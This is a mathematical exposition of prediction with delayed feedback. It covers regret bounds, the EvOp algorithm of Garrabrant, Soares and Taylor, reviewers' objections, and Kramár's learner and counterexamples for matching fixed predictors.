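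This second description makes D easy to estimate for Garrabrant's sequence. At each position, almost all the earlier predictions have not yet been scored, so D is about 1 + 2 + ... + n, or n²/2, and its square root is about 0.71n. For a million predictions, the guarantee therefore allows a regret of about 707,000, even if the constant factor is only 1. But a learner that always outputs 1/2 has a total squared error of 250,000, so its regret is at most that.

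The figure is similar for the environment with growing blocks. If each coin's result arrives at the end of its block, D is about 0.41n² after a completed block, and its square root is about 0.64n. The formal definition in Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's paper makes feedback even slower than their description does. Only about log10(n) of the first n outcomes are available at position n, so D is again about n²/2.

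The guarantee can still be useful when delays grow without limit, as long as D grows more slowly than n². Suppose the answer to prediction t arrives √t predictions later. After a million predictions, D is about 670 million and its square root is about 26,000, which is 2.6 per cent of the number of predictions. This percentage goes to zero as the sequence gets longer. Garrabrant's sequence is worse because the computation needed for each bit grows exponentially, so the share of predictions with answers shrinks towards zero.

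Some losses allow better guarantees because they curve upwards around their minimum. Squared error does, and so does log loss if the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) presents a single algorithm that adapts to the type of loss, which need not be specified in advance. The table gives its guarantees for predicting one probability at a time, omitting constant and very slowly growing factors. P is the largest number of predictions waiting for answers at once, and the last column assumes that P is close to n and D is close to n²/2.

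| Type of loss | Limit on regret | With nearly all predictions waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Any convex loss | √(n + D) | 0.71n |
| Squared error | log n + the smaller of P log n and √D | 0.71n |
| Log loss, with probabilities kept away from 0 and 1 | log n + the smaller of P log n and √D | 0.71n |

Curvature helps a great deal when few predictions are waiting. With a million predictions and at most 100 waiting at any time, P log n is about 1,400 (using the natural logarithm), while √D can be as large as 10,000. When nearly all the predictions are waiting, P log n is larger than n, and the limit is again √D.

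Qiu and colleagues also address the problem that broke the mixture bound, where the learner updates different weights from those it used to make the prediction. Their method for combining predictors reserves a share of the old weights for each waiting prediction. When the answer arrives, the method applies it to those reserved weights, which restores a cancellation like the one in the mixture bound. If P predictions are waiting, the share for a new one is 1/(P + 1). The method drops any predictor whose learning rate, which controls how strongly each answer changes its weight, is higher than this share. For example, a predictor with a learning rate of 0.01 drops out once 100 predictions are waiting. If the number waiting grows without limit, every predictor with a fixed positive learning rate eventually drops out.

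Another refinement helps when a few answers take exceptionally long. Ryabchenko and colleagues let the learner skip some predictions. Each skipped prediction adds at most a constant to the regret, and its delay no longer counts towards D. On Garrabrant's sequence, the earliest predictions have the longest delays. Skipping the first tenth of the predictions adds about 0.1n and lowers √D from 0.71n to 0.64n, so the total rises to 0.74n. Skipping more raises it further.

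A better algorithm also can't improve the general guarantee by more than a constant factor. Ryabchenko and colleagues note that the older results for fixed delays imply a lower limit of order √(n + D) for convex losses. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) proves a similar limit using repeated losses, much like the repeated coins. Any learner for feedback that arrives d rounds late can be turned into a learner for immediate feedback by running it for d + 1 rounds on each item and outputting its average answer. This works because the original learner doesn't need the result for the current item in any of those rounds. Some sequence of L items gives the new learner a regret of order √L. If each item in that sequence appears d + 1 times in a row, the original learner's regret is exactly d + 1 times as large.

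With blocks of fixed length, chance deviations still average out. If 10,000 fair coins are each repeated 100 times, the number of coins that come up 1 typically differs from half by about 50, which shifts 5,000 positions out of a million. This fraction shrinks as more coins arrive, but it never shrinks in the growing-block environment, because the latest coin always fills nine tenths of the sequence.

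Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor therefore aimed for convergence to the Bayes-optimal predictions rather than low regret. Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two predictors only on predictions made after the result of the previous comparison is known, so a gambler gets credit for each coin at most once.

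## Scoring predictors only on predictions made after feedback

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that EvOp (short for "eventually optimal") converges to the right predictions on any part of a sequence where some predictor on its list already makes them, even when results arrive later and later.

In April 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where all three authors worked, announced the result in a blog post, *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*. In the post's example of the kind of judgement they wanted, a reasoner that has seen that the digits of π are evenly spread should give a probability of roughly 10 per cent to the claim that the 10^100-th digit is a 7, even though it can't compute that digit.

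Such facts may be mixed with others that no predictor can handle. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a sequence that alternates between facts about distant digits of π and facts about which programs halt. EvOp therefore lets each predictor abstain, as in subsequence induction, and has a separate guarantee for each set of positions on which a predictor answers. The right predictions are the Bayes-optimal ones. The formal definition of a Bayes-optimal predictor also requires that, with probability 1, the result of everything it predicts eventually arrives.

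### Independent subsequences

A list of positions is an *independent subsequence* if the learner sees the result at each listed position before it predicts the next one. In the environment with growing blocks of repeated coins, the first positions of the blocks (1, 2, 12, 112, ...) form an independent subsequence, because each result arrives at the end of its block. Positions 2 and 3 do not, because the learner predicts both before it learns anything about the second coin.

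The earlier attempt to repair SIA also tested programs at widely spaced positions, but it used the same positions for every program. EvOp builds a separate subsequence for each pair of predictors from positions where the two disagree, so a predictor that keeps disagreeing with a Bayes-optimal one can't avoid being tested where they disagree.

### The algorithm

The learner numbers its predictors 1, 2, 3, ... and fixes ε between 0 and 1. To compare predictor i with predictor j at a resolution m, it goes through the positions in order.

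1. It looks for the first position where both predictors answer and their answers differ by more than 1/m.
2. It waits for the result at that position and ignores every disagreement in the meantime.
3. When the result arrives, it adds to predictor i's score

   loss of i − loss of j − ρε/(2m²)

   and returns to step 1.

Lower scores are better. ρ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. For squared error, ρ is 2, so the last term, the *bias*, is ε/m². The bias lowers predictor i's score whatever the result. When the learner scores j against i, the bias lowers j's score in the same way.

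Each predictor then gets an overall score, which is its worst comparison:

worst(i) = the largest value of i − j − m + (score of i against j at resolution m), over all j ≥ 1 and m ≥ 0.

At each position, the learner considers the predictors that answer there and copies the one with the lowest overall score. It doesn't average the predictors as a mixture would.

At m = 0, a test would require the two answers to differ by more than infinity, so there are no tests and the score is zero. Taking j = 1 then shows that worst(i) is always at least i − 1, so predictors far down the list start at a disadvantage. The terms −j and −m make it harder for a rival to damage a predictor's overall score if the rival comes late in the list or the learner has to compare the two at a fine resolution.

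These terms also keep the computation finite. Under squared error, each test adds at most 1 to a predictor's total error. With R results, the learner can therefore ignore every combination where j + m is larger than about R, and every predictor more than about R places below the first one that always answers. In the first example of delayed feedback, the learner has about 40 results at position 1,000,000. If the first predictor on the list always answers, the learner needs to consider only about the first 40 predictors.

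### The repeated coin under EvOp

Suppose the list consists of the gambler that always outputs 1, the gambler that always outputs 0 and the constant 1/2 predictor, in that order. The loss is squared error and ε is 1/2. Each gambler differs from the constant 1/2 predictor by exactly 1/2, which is not more than 1/2 but is more than 1/3, so the comparison between them begins at m = 3. The bias there is

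(1/2)/3² = 1/18, or 0.056.

The first disagreement in each block is at the block's first position. The learner then waits until the block ends, so it makes one comparison per coin. In each comparison, the constant 1/2 predictor loses 0.25, while the gambler loses 0 if it guessed correctly and 1 if it didn't. The gambler therefore falls behind by 0.25 per coin on average, and its score still rises by 0.194 per coin after the bias is subtracted.

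For the coins 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 from the earlier example, the table compares the gambler's total loss over all positions with the scores that EvOp uses.

| Result | Total loss of always 1, minus that of constant 1/2 | Score of always 1 against constant 1/2 | Score of constant 1/2 against always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 7.25 | 0.39 | −0.61 |
| 1 | −17.75 | 0.08 | −0.42 |
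| 0 | 732.25 | 0.78 | −1.22 |
| 1 | −1,767.75 | 0.47 | −1.03 |

The difference in total loss changes sign with every coin and keeps growing. EvOp's scores change by less than 1 each time, so the gambler can't recover all its past losses with one lucky guess.

The constant 1/2 predictor is third on the list, so its overall score starts at 2. It rises above 2 only if a gambler is extremely lucky, for instance if the first 16 coins all come up 1. The chance that it ever rises above 2 is below 1 in 10,000. The first gambler's overall score is at least 1 − 3 − 3 plus its score against the constant predictor, so its overall score is above 2 once its score against the constant predictor exceeds 7. If the coins keep alternating, the learner switches permanently to 1/2 after the 38th coin.

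By then the learner has made about 10^37 predictions, almost all of them copied from a gambler. If the constant 1/2 predictor had been first on the list, the learner would have followed it from the beginning.

### Why it converges

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any Bayes-optimal predictor z on the list, the difference between EvOp's loss and z's loss at the positions where z answers goes to zero with probability 1. Their proof also shows that EvOp's predictions converge to z's at those positions.

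Its first part shows that z's overall score never rises above some finite number B. Under squared error this comes down to a piece of algebra. Let q be z's probability of a 1, let a rival output q + d, and let x be the bit that occurs. Then

loss of z − loss of rival = 2d(x − q) − d².

The average of x, given the information available to z, is q, so the first term, which represents luck, averages zero. The second term is the rival's expected penalty for differing from the right probability. For the gambler, d is 1/2, so the luck term is plus or minus 1/2 and the penalty is 1/4.

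Independence matters when the learner adds these terms together. At each test, z already has the results of all the earlier tests, so the next luck term still averages zero given everything before it. If the learner counted every position in a block, the same luck would enter the sum thousands of times.

The luck term is at most a fixed multiple of d, so a rival can have large lucky swings only if it also has large penalties. The paper uses this to prove that after any given number of tests, the chance that luck exceeds the penalties by M or more is at most e^(−bM). Here b is ρ/κ², where κ is the steepest slope of the loss. For squared error κ is 2, so b is 1/2.

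That controls one rival at one time, but a long list gives luck many chances. A rival j at resolution m can push z's overall score above B only if z's score against it exceeds B − z + j + m. The probability of this falls exponentially as j + m grows, so the probabilities for all the rivals and resolutions add up to a finite number, which goes to zero as B grows. (The published calculation treats one factor as constant when it actually grows like m². The exponential falls faster than that, so the sum is still finite.)

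The bias limits the effect of luck over an unlimited number of tests. After t tests, luck must exceed the penalties by an extra tρε/(2m²) to produce the same score. The longer a rival takes to build up a lead, the larger that lead has to be, so the chances add up to a finite number over all t. Another proof could avoid the bias by using Ville's inequality, a standard theorem about fair betting that limits the chance that a lucky lead ever reaches a given size, however many bets there are.

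The second part of the proof considers a predictor j that, for some m, differs from z by more than 1/m infinitely often. Every result that z predicts eventually arrives, so the learner never waits forever and tests j against z infinitely many times. At each test, j's expected loss exceeds z's by at least ρ/(2m²). The bias offsets only a fraction ε of that excess, which is why ε has to be less than 1. Chance can't cancel the remainder indefinitely, so j's score against z grows at least in proportion to the number of tests, and worst(j) goes to infinity.

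Since worst(i) is at least i − 1, only finitely many predictors can ever have an overall score of B or less. Among these, any that keep differing from z eventually score above B, and the rest either converge to z's answers or stop answering at the same positions as z. So from some point on, whenever z answers, the learner can only copy a predictor that agrees with z in the limit.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an external reviewer objected that an earlier version of this proof took an inequality that holds for a fixed number of tests and applied it to a number that depends on chance. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable work, and suggested proving the bound separately for each possible number of tests, which a later version does.

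The theorem requires a loss that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere and has a slope no steeper than κ. Squared error meets both conditions. Log loss meets the slope condition only if the predicted probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1.

### How long convergence takes

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a limit on how long EvOp takes to match z when the list of predictors is finite and every predictor always answers. Let g(n) be a position by which the result at position n has arrived, and let h(n) be a position by which any predictor that differs from z has disagreed with it again after n. Each step consists of one test and the wait for the next, and takes EvOp from position n to about h(g(n)). With probability at least 1 − p, EvOp matches z exactly after a number of steps proportional to log(1/p).

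On the growing blocks, each step multiplies the position by about ten. With the three predictors and the constants from the example, the paper's formula requires about 7,000 coins for 99 per cent confidence that the learner has settled on 1/2. A direct calculation shows that about 100 coins are enough, but even 100 coins fill about 10^99 positions.

The wait is much longer when the learner has to compute the results. Suppose again that bit n takes 2^n steps to compute and that the learner has n² steps at position n. If the first test is at position 10, its result arrives at position 32. The result of a test at position 32 arrives at position 65,536, and the result of a test there arrives at position 2^32,768, a number with almost 10,000 digits. The learner would need dozens of tests to reject the gamblers. The paper remarks that calling its bounds weak "is an understatement". If the environment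 includes programs that never halt, g is infinite and the bound gives no information.

The order of the list adds another delay. Each test changes a score by little more than 1, and the predictor in place i starts with an overall score of at least i − 1. If the first predictor always answers, the learner can't adopt the one in place 1,000,000 until it has about a million results. There are about a million programs of 20 bits, so the learner can take that long to adopt some of them. A mixture needs only about 20 bits of evidence to make up for such a program's low starting weight. Replacing the terms i and j in the overall score with suitable multiples of their logarithms avoids much of this delay, and the proof still works.

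Better rates are known for milder delays. The same reviewer pointed out that the paper was wrong to describe earlier research as limited to bounded delays. For example, Quanrud and Khashabi's *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* shows that standard algorithms have regret of order √D, where D is the total delay. But like the other bounds based on total delay, this one doesn't rule out following the gamblers when nearly all predictions have no results yet.

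### From random coins to computed bits

The theorem assumes that the environment generates bits at random. The bits that Garrabrant wanted to predict are the results of deterministic computations, so the expected losses in the proof have no obvious meaning for them.

Garrabrant and colleagues try to use algorithmic randomness to extend the result from probability 1 to individual sequences. Each of the proof's two parts establishes a property that holds with probability 1 and that a computation can check in a suitable sense. The paper concludes that Martin-Löf random sequences have both properties, and that EvOp converges on them even if its list contains every program.

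The conclusion has little practical value. The paper's example is the binary expansion of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. No program can predict those bits better than a coin flip, so a learner could always output 1/2. The useful case is pseudorandom bits, which require a definition of randomness relative to a limited class of predictors, such as those that run in polynomial time. The natural definition is a sequence that passes every test a predictor in the class could carry out, but Garrabrant and colleagues knew of no satisfactory way to make this exact. They thought there was strong reason to expect EvOp to converge on such sequences.

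The proof needs z's score against rival j at resolution m to stay below a fixed number plus j + m. The definition of pseudorandom bits used for the midpoint argument doesn't guarantee this, because it limits each predictor's gain by a separate constant, and those constants could grow very fast along the list. A stronger condition, stated in terms of a slower bettor, would guarantee it. The bettor divides its money among all the rivals and resolutions, giving each a share that shrinks exponentially in j + m, and bets each share only at the corresponding test positions. If the bits are unpredictable enough to keep the bettor's total winnings bounded, no single rival can have gained more than the proof allows. As in the midpoint argument, the bits then have to be pseudorandom for something slower than the predictors on the list.

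Garrabrant's original sequence is an example of how EvOp's tests behave on computed bits. When the gambler G makes its second bet, the learner is still waiting for the result of the first. EvOp therefore ignores all of G's predictions in the second block, although the result of the second bet decided what a mixture would do next. The next test counts one prediction, in G's third block.

### Objections to the guarantee

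Open Philanthropy's reviewers, who were assessing a possible grant to MIRI, mostly thought the result added little. One called the impossibility of low regret trivial. If feedback is delayed exponentially, a learner has seen only about log n of the first n results, so it can't tell which predictor to follow. The same reviewer asked why Garrabrant and colleagues had not used an ordinary mixture with whatever results were available, and why delays should matter in the limit if every result eventually arrives.

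The repeated coin answers both questions, because an ordinary mixture keeps switching between the gamblers however many results it has.

Another reviewer doubted that the constant 1/2 predictor has high expected regret in this environment. Its expected regret is large if regret is measured against whichever gambler turns out best after the coins have landed. The paper and the usual theory of online learning with experts both define regret this way. The constant predictor's expected regret is negative against any gambler chosen in advance, because its expected loss is lower than that gambler's.

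A third criticism was that predictors have no sensible way to decide when to abstain, because they receive no description of the computation they are asked about. But in Garrabrant's set-up, the position number can encode that description. In the Benford test, for example, a predictor can decode the sentence φN from the number N before deciding whether to answer.

The criticism that the algorithm needs too much computation is harder to answer. One reviewer thought it almost self-defeating to address a shortage of computing power with an algorithm that has unlimited power. For time-limited predictors, the learner needs less computation than that suggests, because it compares only about as many predictors as it has results, but the waiting times are still hopelessly long.

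EvOp also doesn't check whether its probabilities for related claims are consistent. It might give a program a 70 per cent chance of outputting 1 and a 70 per cent chance of doing anything else. According to MIRI, an algorithm in a companion paper learns such logical relationships but not frequencies, and the two methods appeared difficult to combine.

### When every available predictor is imperfect

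The most restrictive assumption is that some predictor on the list is Bayes-optimal wherever it answers. A constant predictor satisfies this assumption for a pseudorandom sequence with a fixed bias. For most interesting questions about large computations, however, every fast predictor will probably be wrong by some amount, and the learner should then do as well as the best of them. Garrabrant and colleagues left this problem open.

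A small example shows how EvOp can fail at it. Keep the growing blocks of fair coins, but suppose the list contains only these two predictors:

| Predictor | First position in each block | Expected loss there | Rest of the block | Expected loss per position there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.2725 |

Over a block of 1,000 positions, A's expected loss is 250.04 and B's is 272.48. A's advantage grows with the length of the block.

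The two predictors differ by 0.2 at the first position in a block and by 0.15 at the others. Any resolution fine enough to detect the smaller difference also detects the larger one, which comes first, so EvOp tests the predictors at the first position and then waits until the block ends. It therefore compares them only where B is right and A is wrong. A's overall score goes to infinity while B's stays bounded, and EvOp ends up copying B, the worse predictor, forever.

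This can't happen to a Bayes-optimal predictor, because a rival scores worse on average at any tested position where the two disagree. When both predictors are imperfect, each may be better at different positions, so the result depends on which positions the learner tests.

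## Matching two fixed predictors when feedback is late

Matching the better of two predictors is hard for a learner, even when neither predictor ever changes its answer. Garrabrant conjectured in *Concise Open Problem in Logical Uncertainty* that late feedback makes this impossible. János Kramár disproved the conjecture in *All of János Kramár's Comments + Replies* by describing a learner that succeeds. He also found two slowly changing predictors that no learner can match.

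### The conjecture

The environment E can be any infinite sequence of bits. At position n, the learner M can look up E(i) for every i below log n, and then outputs p(n), its probability that bit n is 1. At position 1,000,000, it can look up 13 bits, using natural logarithms. M can be any algorithm, with no limit on its running time, and it is given those bits without having to compute them. One of the two predictors it has to match always outputs 1/3, and the other always outputs 2/3.

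Garrabrant's definition uses two products, taken over i from 1 to n:

against 2/3: ∏ |p(i) + E(i) − 1| / |E(i) − 1/3|

against 1/3: ∏ |p(i) + E(i) − 1| / |E(i) − 2/3|

The numerator is the probability that M gave to the bit that occurred, which is p(i) for a 1 and 1 − p(i) for a 0. The denominator |E(i) − 1/3| is the probability that the constant 2/3 predictor gave to the same bit, which is 2/3 for a 1 and 1/3 for a 0. M is *bad* on E if either product tends to zero as n grows. The conjecture was that every learner is bad on some environment.

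M's *deficit* against a constant is M's total log loss minus the constant's, which equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the corresponding product. M is bad if one of its deficits tends to infinity. A deficit that exceeds every bound but keeps returning to zero doesn't make M bad.

The problem is easy with immediate feedback because, by the mixture bound, an equal mixture of the two constant predictors never has a deficit above 1 bit against either.

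### Why simple learners fail

The same mixture predicts poorly when it receives only the first log n bits. Suppose the sequence repeats 1, 1, 0 forever, so 2/3 is the better constant. Nine of the first 13 bits are 1s, so the 2/3 predictor has 32 times the weight of the other. At position 1,000,000 the mixture outputs 0.657 instead of 0.667. This error adds only about 0.0003 bits of loss per prediction, but the mixture repeats it hundreds of thousands of times before it receives another bit. After a million predictions, its total loss is nearly 700 bits higher than the 2/3 predictor's, and from then on the gap grows roughly in proportion to n^0.54.

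A learner could avoid this leak by copying whichever constant has done better so far. The environment can then output 1 whenever the learner predicts 1/3, and 0 whenever it predicts 2/3. The learner's deficit against the constant it copies stays the same, while its deficit against the other rises by 1 bit per prediction. Neither deficit ever falls, so at least one tends to infinity.

Garrabrant's reason for expecting failure was similar. A learner can easily match one constant predictor by switching to it after falling far enough behind. But once the learner had committed to 2/3, an environment could produce bits that favour 1/3 forever.

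### Kramár's learner

Kramár's learner predicts one constant, with tiny deviations towards the other. It divides the positions into stages long enough that, throughout each stage, the results of the stage before last are available. In his code, the stages start at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 8, 1,097 and about 10^476, and each later stage starts at roughly e to the power of the previous start.

1. It outputs 1/3 for a whole stage while it waits for earlier results. If its deficit against 1/3 is then zero or less, it goes to step 4.
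2. Otherwise, it sets a cap at twice that deficit.
3. It outputs 1/3 + ε for one stage. It chooses ε so small that even a stage made up entirely of 0s would raise the deficit only halfway to the cap. It then outputs exactly 1/3 for another stage while it waits for the results. It repeats this step, with a new ε each time, until the deficit is zero or less.
4. It does the same with 2/3, deviating downwards, and then returns to step 1.

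Let L be the number of positions in a stage and D the distance between the deficit and the cap. Measured in natural logarithms, a 0 costs the learner about 3ε/2 compared with the constant 1/3 predictor, and a 1 gains it about 3ε. Setting ε = D/(3L) makes these amounts D/(2L) and D/L. If two fifths of the bits in the stage are 1s, the learner's deficit falls by

(2/5)D − (3/5)(D/2) = D/10.

With more 1s it falls further. D therefore grows by at least a tenth in any such stage.

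The table shows the possible effects of one stage when the deficit against 1/3 is 10 bits and the cap is 20. The stage has a million positions, so ε is about 0.0000023.

| Share of 1s in the stage | Change in deficit against 1/3 | Change in deficit against 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 bits | −1,000,000 bits |
| 1/3 | 0 | −333,333 bits |
| 2/5 | −1 bit | −200,000 bits |
| 1/2 | −2.5 bits | 0 |
| 1 | −10 bits | +1,000,000 bits |

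If fewer than two fifths of the bits are 1s, the learner may do slightly worse than 1/3, but it does better than 2/3 by at least a fifth of a bit per position. Late stages are so much longer than everything before them that this gain outweighs any earlier deficit against 2/3. Any threshold between 1/3 and 1/2 would also work.

Suppose the learner stays in step 3 forever, so its deficit against 1/3 never reaches the cap. Infinitely many of the stages in which it deviates must have fewer than two fifths 1s, because otherwise D would eventually keep growing by a tenth each time and the learner would recover its deficit. Each such stage, if late enough, makes the learner's deficit against 2/3 negative. Neither deficit tends to infinity, so the learner isn't bad.

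The same reasoning applies if it eventually follows only 2/3. Otherwise, it switches between the constants infinitely often, and each deficit is zero or less infinitely often.

Garrabrant had tried similar algorithms, but had thought that deviations small enough to keep one deficit bounded would be too small to recover it, so the learner would stay stuck on one constant while its deficit against the other kept growing. In Kramár's version, a stage can keep the learner stuck on one constant only if it removes the learner's deficit against the other.

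(Kramár's code contains a small slip. It divides by 2/3 where it should multiply, so its first choice of ε is more than twice what he intended. A later line checks whether a stage of 0s would reach the cap and halves ε if so. In late stages this leaves D growing by about 11 per cent instead of 10, and the proof still works.)

### An environment that always contradicts the learner

A commenter thought the conjecture was obviously true. The commenter suggested that both products go to zero at least as fast as (3/4)^n on the learner's diagonal sequence, because the learner never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2.

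The factor of 3/4, which is 1/2 divided by 2/3, applies only to the constant that favours the bit that occurred. For the other constant, the factor is 1/2 divided by 1/3, or 3/2. Suppose a learner alternates between the outputs 0.5 and 0.49, so the environment produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Over each pair of bits, the learner assigns a combined probability of 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245, and each constant assigns 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.222. The product of the factors therefore grows by about 10 per cent per pair for both constants, although the environment contradicts the learner every time.

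This alternating learner is bad on other sequences, such as all 0s, but Kramár's learner isn't bad on any sequence, including the one that contradicts it. While it follows 1/3, every bit is a 1, so its small upward deviations soon recover its deficit against 1/3. It then switches to 2/3, every bit becomes a 0, and it recovers its deficit against 2/3 in the same way.

It still predicts this sequence very badly. Just before it switches from 1/3 to 2/3, it has given the correct bit a probability of 1/3 for almost the entire sequence so far, so its deficit against 2/3 is almost 1 bit per prediction. It next recovers during an exponentially longer stage. Avoiding badness in Garrabrant's sense therefore doesn't imply low average regret. As we saw with the repeated coins, low average regret is unattainable with such delays.

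### A list of constants

Garrabrant wanted to match a whole list of predictors and asked whether the method extended to three. Kramár extended it to any infinite list of constants, such as all the fractions between 0 and 1. (The list can't include 0 or 1, because following either could cost an infinite loss on a single bit.)

The list must repeat each constant infinitely often. The learner follows one constant, a, and sets a cap at twice its deficit against a. It then deviates from a towards each of the other constants in order, moving on from a constant b when its deficit against b is zero or less. It stops following a when its deficit against a is zero or less.

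For any two constants, some share of 1s gives them equal losses. This share is 1/2 for 1/3 and 2/3, and about 0.73 for 0.5 and 0.9. Kramár places the threshold between a and that share, so the threshold depends on the pair. In a stage on a's side of the threshold, following a gives a lower loss than following b. The difference is proportional to the stage's length and eventually exceeds any earlier deficit against b. In a stage on the other side, the deviations recover a fixed fraction of the distance to the cap.

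If the learner follows a forever and keeps moving through the list, its deficit against a stays below the cap. It also tests every other constant infinitely often, and its deficit against each one returns to zero or less each time. If the learner instead gets stuck at some b, only finitely many of the stages in which it deviates can be on a's side of the threshold. The rest reduce the deficit against a until the learner stops following a and follows the next constant on the list. If this keeps happening, the learner follows every constant infinitely often.

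### Two predictors that approach each other

The method fails when the predictors can change over time. Kramár's counterexample uses

A1(n) = 1/2 − 1/(n+3)

A2(n) = 1/2 + 1/(n+3).

The two fixed predictors output 1/4 and 3/4 at position 1, and 0.49 and 0.51 at position 97. For every learner, there is an environment on which the learner's deficit against one of these predictors tends to infinity.

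The environment uses the same stages as Kramár's learner. M can look up only the first log n bits, so every prediction it makes during a stage depends only on bits from before that stage. The environment can therefore work out all of these predictions before choosing any of the stage's bits.

M gains nothing by leaving the range between A1 and A2. The environment returns 0 when M outputs A2 or above and 1 when M outputs A1 or below, so a more extreme output only increases M's loss. Within this range, differences in log loss are almost proportional to differences in probability. The errors are of order 1/n² and have a finite sum, so the environment can track differences in probability instead.

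Let g = 2/(n+3) be the distance between the two predictors at a position, and let q be M's place between them, from 0 at A1 to 1 at A2. Each bit changes the deficits, measured in probability, as follows.

| Bit | Change in deficit against A1 | Change in deficit against A2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −gq | +g(1−q) |
| 0 | +gq | −g(1−q) |

In the k-th stage, the environment first adds up g(1−q), M's distance from A2, over all positions. If the total is at least 1, it outputs 1s throughout the stage, and M's deficit against A2 rises by at least 1.

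If the total is below 1, M has stayed very close to A2 for almost the whole stage. The environment outputs 0s at the positions where q is highest, stopping before their distances from A2 add up to more than 1/(k(k−1)). It chooses the remaining bits so that their effects on both deficits nearly cancel, without reducing the deficit against A2.

Over the sixth stage, which runs from position 1,097 to about 10^476, the distances between A1 and A2 add up to about 2,178. So if M's distances from A2 total less than 1, its distances from A1 total more than 2,177. The selected positions lower the deficit against A2 by at most 1/30 but raise the deficit against A1 by at least 68. The remaining positions change each deficit by less than 0.1. The imbalance is far greater in later stages.

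The permitted reductions in the deficit against A2, 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 and so on, add up to 1. So if the environment outputs only 1s in infinitely many stages, the deficit against A2 tends to infinity. If it does so in only finitely many stages, every later stage raises the deficit against A1 by at least 1, and that deficit tends to infinity instead.

A compromise between the predictors can't prevent M's failure. Whatever the bits are, a learner that always outputs 1/2 beats the average loss of the constant predictors 1/3 and 2/3 by 0.085 bits per prediction, but it beats the average loss of A1 and A2 by less than 0.87 bits over the entire infinite sequence. The threshold in Kramár's learner also has no equivalent here, because A1 and A2 have equal losses when half the bits are 1s, and A1's predictions approach 1/2, so no fixed threshold stays between those predictions and 1/2.

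Both predictors are short, fast programs, so any list of all fast predictors includes them. With feedback this late, no learner can match every predictor on such a list, even in Garrabrant's weak sense.

### Every constant at once

Kramár also argued that no learner can match every constant between 0 and 1. His learner can't take turns following all of them because the real numbers in that range, unlike the fractions, can't be put in a list.

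Kramár's argument, which he described as "handwavy", uses independent flips of a coin whose bias q is incompressible, meaning that no program can produce its digits from a much shorter description, so the learner has to estimate q from the flips it has seen. He assumed that it can't do much better than Laplace's rule, which estimates the bias as (h+1)/(m+2) after h 1s in m flips. With log n flips, the typical error is √(q(1−q)/log n).

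An error of this size adds about 1/(2 log n) to the expected log loss per prediction, using natural logarithms. Kramár's figure is twice as large because he left out a factor of 1/2, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. After a million predictions, the expected deficit against the constant q predictor is over 50,000 bits. Kramár used the law of the iterated logarithm to argue that random fluctuations are too small to offset this deficit.

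That last step treats the errors at different positions as if they were independent, but the same 13 flips determine every prediction from about position 442,000 to position 1,200,000, so a lucky estimate could remain accurate for a very long time. The argument can be repaired for Laplace's rule, because each new flip moves the estimate by an amount of order 1/log n, so two successive estimates can't both be extremely close to q. At least one of them must add an amount of order n/(log n)² to the learner's loss, which is still far larger than the fluctuations due to luck. A full proof would also have to cover learners that use other rules.

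### Which parts other people checked

A reader posting as TsviBT asked Kramár to explain why D grows by a tenth. Garrabrant replied with the calculation and said he thought he believed the claim but still wanted to verify it with Kramár. He later described his conjecture as disproved. According to another comment, the error from approximating logarithms by straight lines vanishes because the learner can wait at 1/3 until the stages are long enough.

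Nobody in that discussion checked the extension to a list or the counterexample. The counterexample has one small gap, because a step divides by M's total distance from A2, which is zero if M copies A2 exactly throughout a stage. In that case, the environment can output 0s for the whole stage, which raises the deficit against A1 by the full distance between the predictors.

### Undefeated predictors

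In Garrabrant's next open problem, the learner only has to find a predictor that no other predictor consistently beats, which is a weaker requirement than matching every predictor.

The predictors in this problem are pairs of a program and a number k. The program receives only the position n and has n^k steps to output a probability. If it doesn't finish, its answer is 1/2. A predictor Q *defeats* P on a sequence e1, e2, e3, ... if the product

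∏ |1 − e_i − P(i)| / |1 − e_i − Q(i)|

tends to zero. Each factor is the probability that P gave to the correct bit divided by the probability that Q gave to it. Q therefore defeats P when its lead in log loss tends to infinity. P is *undefeated* if no predictor of this kind defeats it. In these terms, Kramár's learner is one that no constant on its list defeats.

Garrabrant asked whether some algorithm can read the first n bits of any sequence and name a predictor, so that it names only undefeated predictors once n is large enough. The algorithm has to succeed only on sequences that have an undefeated predictor. Its running time is unlimited, and it may keep switching between undefeated predictors. A learner with late feedback could run such an algorithm on the bits it has seen and use the predictor it names.

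The problem came from the repeated coin. In *second failure of inductive learning with a delay in feedback*, Garrabrant expected a solution to use the fact that no predictor, not even the gambler G, defeats the constant 1/2 predictor on the repeated coin.

This fact has a short proof if real fair coins replace the pseudorandom bits. If a rival would gain u bits on the constant 1/2 predictor from one result of a coin in some block, it would lose at least u bits from the other result, because log2(2x) + log2(2(1−x)) is never positive, where x is the probability the rival gives to one result. The rival's lead therefore never exceeds the total from a series of fair bets whose stakes depend only on the block. By symmetry, this total is as likely to tend to minus infinity as to plus infinity. Because the bets are independent, Kolmogorov's zero-one law implies that each of these outcomes has probability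 0 or 1. They can't both have probability 1, so both have probability 0. Since there are only countably many programs, and therefore countably many rivals, with probability 1 none of them defeats the constant 1/2 predictor.

Another predictor, H, beats G. H copies G except at the first position of each block where G bets, and there it outputs 1/2. The two therefore differ on only one prediction per coin. H loses 0.415 bits relative to G if the coin comes up 1 and gains 0.585 bits if it comes up 0, an average gain of 0.085 bits per coin. After 1,000 of these blocks, H is typically about 85 bits ahead, give or take 16, and its lead tends to infinity.

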